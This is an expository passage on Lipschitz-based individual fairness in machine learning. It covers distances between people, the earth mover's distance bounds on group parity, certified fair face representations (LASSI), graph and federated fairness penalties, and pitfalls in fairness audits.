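Defining fairness this way solves only part of the problem. A Lipschitz condition can require a decision rule to treat similar people similarly, but someone must first decide who counts as similar. The condition doesn't require the decisions to be correct, and it guarantees similar average outcomes for two groups only if the chosen distance places the groups close together.

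### Similar people, similar chances

*Fairness Through Awareness* considers rules that give each person a probability of each outcome. Write $M(x)$ for the probabilities that the rule gives person $x$, and $d(x,y)$ for the distance between two people, from 0 to 1. The rule is individually fair if every pair satisfies

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ is the difference between their chances of a yes. The rule therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under these distances.

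The definition uses probabilities so that treatment can change gradually between similar people. Suppose eleven loan applicants stand in a row, each 0.1 from the next. A cutoff anywhere in the row gives two neighbours opposite decisions, so their chances differ by 1 although they are only 0.1 apart. A rule without chance would therefore have to give all eleven the same decision. A lottery that gives them chances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 meets the condition exactly. However, lecture slides from Duke University point out that the guarantee covers only the chances, so two nearly identical applicants can still get different results from the draw.

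The constants in earlier sections use distances between pixels or representations, which come from the data format or from training. The distance $d$ is instead a judgement about how similar people are for a particular task. A lender might encode two applicants with the same income and repayment record but different postcodes as vectors 100 units apart, even though the distance between them under $d$ is 0. A network with a Euclidean constant of 0.001 could then give them chances of approval that differ by 0.1, when the fairness condition requires them to be equal. Conversely, a network with a very large Euclidean constant can be individually fair if its outputs change sharply only between people who are far apart under $d$.

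*Fairness Through Awareness* suggests that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply the distance, which would be public and open to revision. It acknowledges that justifying such a distance is among the hardest parts of the approach. According to the Duke slides, any classifier counts as fair under some distance. For example, a lender's existing rule would count as fair if the lender defined the distance between two people as the difference between the chances the rule gives them. The slides also warn that a good distance may be harder to learn than a good classifier.

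Even a perfect distance wouldn't make the decisions accurate. The model in the previous section that always outputs "no" treats everyone the same, so it is individually fair under every distance.

### When groups get equal average outcomes

Statistical parity, a form of group fairness, requires two groups to have the same average chance of each outcome. It can hold while individuals are treated badly. An employer could interview equal shares of two groups but deliberately pick unqualified members of one, to build a case for rejecting that group later. A suitable Lipschitz condition prevents this because it requires qualified people in that group to have nearly the same chance of an interview as similar people in the other.

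Whether individual fairness also produces parity depends on the earth mover's distance between the groups. Picture each group $S$ and $T$ as a pile of earth with total mass 1, spread evenly over its members. The earth mover's distance is the lowest cost of turning one pile into the other, where moving a mass $h(x,y)$ from $x$ to $y$ costs $h(x,y)\,d(x,y)$:

$$d_{\text{EM}}(S,T) = \min_h \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\, d(x,y).$$

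The earth mover's distance between $S$ and $T$ is the smallest average distance between matched people, over all ways of matching members of $S$ with members of $T$. Under an individually fair rule, two matched people's chances of a given outcome differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the earth mover's distance. *Fairness Through Awareness* also proves that no smaller bound is possible when no two people are more than 1 apart, because some individually fair rule then produces a gap as large as the earth mover's distance.

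The paper's example of a loan advertisement shows how parity can fail. Here it is with 1,000 people:

| Group | Lower credit scores | Higher credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 |
| T | 90 | 810 |

Suppose the distance is 0 between people in the same credit band and 1 between people in different bands. A lender can then show the better offer to everyone in the higher band and nobody else. This rule is individually fair, but 10% of S and 90% of T see the better offer. The earth mover's distance between S and T is also 0.8, because turning S's distribution into T's means moving 80% of the mass from the lower band to the higher one, over a distance of 1. If the bands were only 0.25 apart, no individually fair rule could produce a gap above 0.2.

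A hostile lender could exploit this by replacing the worse offer with a message designed to drive people away. The message would reach 90% of S and only 10% of T, even though half of the people who saw it would belong to T.

*Fairness Through Awareness* proposes a repair for cases where society wants parity anyway. It drops the Lipschitz condition between S and T but keeps it within each group. It randomly matches each member of S with a member of T, using probabilities that keep the average distance small, and gives them the same treatment as their match. In the example, a lower-scoring member of S would have an 8/9 probability of being matched with a higher-scoring member of T. If the lender kept its rule for T, that person would usually see the better offer, while a member of T with the same score never would. When the groups are far apart under $d$, we have to choose between parity and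 treating similar people alike across groups.

### Certified representations of faces

For photographs, pixel distance is a poor measure of which people are similar. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity with a generative model, which can turn a photograph into a code and the code back into the photograph. Their method, LASSI, works as follows:

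1. Average the codes of photographs with an attribute, such as pale skin, and subtract the average for photographs without it. The result is a direction $a$.
2. For a photograph with code $z$, count every code $z + ta$ with $|t| \le \epsilon$ as similar. Decoding these shows roughly the same face with lighter or darker skin.
3. Train an encoder to give all points on this line nearly the same representation, while keeping the information needed for the task.
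4. Add random noise to the codes and use the encoder's typical output, which gives a distance $r$ that the representation can't exceed along the line, with high probability.
5. Use randomised smoothing on the classifier to find a radius within which its answer can't change. If this radius is larger than $r$, every similar face provably gets the same answer.

This condition is local and treats any two inputs as either similar or not. It limits how much the encoder's output can change in the chosen directions, but the output can still change sharply in every other direction.

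Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on CelebA photographs, with a classifier that predicts whether a person is smiling. They compared it with ordinary training and with training on extra images generated along the line. The table gives the percentage of 312 test photographs with a fairness certificate, followed by the percentage accuracy.

| Attributes varied | Certified: ordinary | Certified: extra images | Certified: LASSI | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: extra images | Accuracy: LASSI |
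|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6 | 12.2 | 98.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Youth | 38.2 | 43.0 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4 | 13.7 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0 | 3.6 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |

LASSI certified far more photographs without losing as much as one point of accuracy. On FairFace, a collection balanced by race, the task was to predict whether a person is over 30, and the attribute varied was whether the person is Black. The share of photographs certified rose from 5.7% to 95.0%, and accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.0%.

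The result depends heavily on how we define similarity. When Peychev and colleagues computed the pale-skin direction from a linear classifier and used a different $\epsilon$, the share of photographs certified under ordinary training rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. With training on extra images, the share was 90.3%, only 8.5 points below LASSI's. They also note that the generative model may miss faces that a person would consider similar, so a certificate may not carry over to real photographs.

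Certificates also do not measure accuracy or group fairness. A classifier that gave every photograph the same answer could receive a certificate for all of them.

### Penalties on slopes and on losses

*Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi, 2024) applies a Lipschitz penalty to graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, such as researchers linked by joint papers. The method, JacoLip, computes the Jacobian of each item's output with respect to that item's own features and adds the largest Frobenius norm among these Jacobians to the training loss. Jia et al. call this norm a Lipschitz bound, but it measures slopes only at items in the graph and leaves out the effect of changes to an item's neighbours.

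Fairness in this study means that the items most similar to a given item in the input should also be the most similar in the output, and in the same order. A score of 100 means perfect agreement among the top ten. JacoLip raised the score of ordinary neural networks by 0.6 to 6.3 points in six comparisons on a citation network and two co-authorship networks, with similarity based on features. Accuracy rose in three of the comparisons and fell by at most 0.25 points in the others. The largest gain came from adding JacoLip to Redress, an existing method that trains for the ranking directly. On the network of computer scientists, the score rose from 55.0 to 68.2.

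A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this kind of fairness. Suppose a function sends 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Its constant is 0.2, but it sends 1 farther from 0 than it sends 2, even though 1 started closer. The improvement is therefore an experimental finding that the bound doesn't explain. The study also has no protected groups, so it can't show whether the penalty helps a group that the model serves badly.

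*LipFed* (Selialia, Chandio and colleagues, 2025) does address subgroups in federated learning, where separate clients, such as hospitals, train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the copies. The method is meant to prevent models that look fair for each attribute separately but are unfair to people with a particular combination of attributes. For example, suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts all the Black men and white women but no one else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women.

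LipFed compares losses rather than outputs. Each client sends the server its average loss on each subgroup, with noise added for privacy. The server compares this loss with a weighted average for similar subgroups on other clients, and training penalises the client's model if the total difference exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$. Selialia and colleagues present this as a Lipschitz constraint, but they assume that subgroups with a shared attribute are similar enough to use one tolerance for all, instead of measuring how far apart the subgroups are.

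Across six datasets, LipFed reduced the variance in true positive rates between subgroups by up to 49%. Adding it to other federated methods reduced their subgroup bias by up to 25%. However, most of the groups were classes, such as digits or facial emotions, on clients with different amounts of image noise. The variance between broader groups sometimes increased.

Unlike a network's Lipschitz constant, the losses that LipFed compares depend on the correct answers, so they can reveal a subgroup with many errors. But the constraint requires only that losses be similar, so a model can satisfy it by doing worse on the better-served subgroup. Only the ordinary training loss discourages this.

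### Thresholds that come from the model under test

Auditors also need a way to compare models. Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, show that a common shortcut can reverse the comparison. They study models in which one encoder serves several prediction tasks. The audit takes the gap between two predictions, subtracts a tolerance $\delta$, counts negative results as zero, and averages:

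$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{gap} - \delta,\, 0)\big].$$

In the shortcut, the tolerance $\delta$ comes from distances between the model's own representations. A model that spreads its representations further apart gets a larger tolerance, and therefore a lower bias, even if its predictions don't change. Suppose every gap is 0.5 for one model and 0.6 for another, and their tolerances are 0.2 and 0.4. The biases are 0.3 and 0.2, so the model with the larger gaps looks fairer. Ding and colleagues call this threshold confounding. It resembles the rescaling problem from the first section, although they use cosine distance, which depends on the angles between vectors, not their lengths.

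They measured the effect on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with models that predict outcomes such as death and length of stay. The tolerances ranged from 0.275 to 0.416, a factor of 1.51. The table compares their method, ReLiF, which includes a Lipschitz penalty, with three methods that balance the tasks in training. The last column gives the bias at each method's own tolerance, estimated by interpolating between the values the paper reports for other tolerances.

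| Method | Own tolerance | Bias at shared tolerance of 0.275 | Estimated bias at own tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.365 | 0.192 | 0.136 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.416 | 0.209 | 0.126 |
| ReLiF | 0.275 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| FairGrad | 0.394 | 0.229 | 0.156 |

GradNorm has the lowest bias with a shared tolerance, but with separate tolerances uncertainty weighting would overtake it and ReLiF would fall from third to last. On eICU, another intensive-care database, Ding and colleagues found that the CATS method moved from seventh place to first when they switched to a shared tolerance. The leading methods there were nearly tied, at 0.300 to 0.307 over only three runs, so the new order is uncertain too.

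They also prove that the ranking of two models can't change if their difference in bias at the shared tolerance is larger than the sum of the distances from their own tolerances to the shared one. For GradNorm and uncertainty weighting, the difference is 0.017 and the sum is about 0.23, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their ranking.

To fix this, they choose one tolerance from reference data and use it for every model. The choice still matters, and 0.275 is also the average tolerance that ReLiF produced. But GradNorm, not ReLiF, had the lowest bias at all five shared tolerances they tried, from 0.15 to 0.45.

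A shared tolerance makes the scores comparable, but doesn't make them a good measure of fairness to patients. The audit compares one task's score for one patient with another task's score for a randomly drawn patient, without checking that the two patients are similar. ReLiF's most striking result, a bias of 0.006 compared with at least 0.214 for other methods, comes from photographs of rooms and has the same limitation.

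### Audits based on nearest neighbours

When no agreed distance exists, auditors often use the Euclidean distance between people's recorded features. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, do this for simplicity, but note that choosing a faithful distance requires deep knowledge of the application. They compute the ratio of output difference to input distance for every pair of people and take the 99th percentile, which is more stable than the maximum. They count a model as fair if this value is at most 1.

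This percentile can miss serious unfairness. Suppose 1,000 people form 500 pairs of near-twins, and the model gives the twins in each pair opposite decisions. If people in different pairs are at least 1 apart, only the 500 twin pairs have ratios above 1. They make up 0.1% of the 499,500 possible pairs, so the model passes even though everyone has a near-twin with the opposite result.

Another of their measures, consistency, compares each person's prediction only with the average prediction for that person's nearest neighbours. Averaging can also hide differences. If someone has a prediction of 0.5 and four neighbours with predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the neighbours' average is 0.5 and the measure shows no inconsistency.

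The result may also depend on small errors in the data. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, keeps a model's predictions fixed and moves each person's features by at most $\epsilon$. The distance between two people can then change by at most $2\epsilon$, so a neighbour can get $2\epsilon$ farther away while an outsider gets $2\epsilon$ closer. If the nearest outsider was more than $4\epsilon$ farther away than the farthest neighbour (0.2 when $\epsilon = 0.05$), the set of neighbours can't change, and neither can the audit score.

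If the gap between neighbours and outsiders is smaller, some neighbours may be replaced. When the score is an average of ten comparisons, each scored from 0 to 1, replacing one neighbour can change it by at most 0.1. Maity tested this with logistic regression on census incomes, responses to bank marketing, and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records. Larger changes to the features replaced more neighbours in every dataset, and the scores varied more. COMPAS was the least stable, which Maity attributes to smaller gaps.

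Stability also depended on how an audit combined its comparisons. Scores based on the median, or on an average without the extremes, varied less than those based on the worst neighbour. But the worst-neighbour score is closest to the original Lipschitz condition, which must hold for every pair. The median is stable partly because it ignores a minority of bad comparisons. If four of a person's ten nearest neighbours get the opposite decision, the median still shows perfect agreement.
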